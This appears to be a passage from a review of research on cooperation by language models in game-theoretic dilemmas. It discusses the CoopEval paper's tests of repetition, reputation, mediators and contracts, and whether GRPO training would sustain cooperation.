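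In the last round of the shared-pool game, keeping one's money always pays more, whatever happened before, so a player maximizing only its own payoff would ignore the record of past play. Showing that record lowered contributions by about 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 12 at the final stage, though the effect varied greatly between model families. This looks more like a habit of responding to past behaviour than a calculation about future rewards, so the folk theorem's explanation of cooperation, which relies on future rewards, doesn't fit it well.

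### Changing the game instead of the model

Training can make a model cooperate, but only if its developer wants to train it that way. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to moral fine-tuning in *CoopEval*, and test changes to the game that should make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. The six models they tested, which included members of Google's Gemini 3 family, consistently defected when they played a dilemma only once.

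The paper tests four mechanisms: repeating the game with the same partner, showing new partners each player's record, letting players delegate their moves to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts. It proves that each can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game.

With the payoffs used so far, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the co-player delegates, the agent gets 4 by delegating and 1 by defecting on its own. If the co-player defects on its own, the agent gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, because the mediator defects for it. Under a contract in which a lone defector pays its partner 2, defecting against a cooperator brings 3 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the co-player does.

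Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation. Repetition was much less effective when partners changed. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common, and cooperation under the mechanisms increased. The models' written explanations mostly appealed to self-interest.

These tests show that existing models can respond to incentives described in a prompt. No model learned from rewards, and the simulated selection changed only how common each model was, so the tests don't show whether GRPO would preserve cooperation under a contract or a mediator. The comparison of sampled rewards gives some reason for optimism. Under the contract above, the same four combinations of moves would earn 4, 3, 2 and 1, and cooperating would have the higher average advantage even though GRPO ignores the co-player's response.
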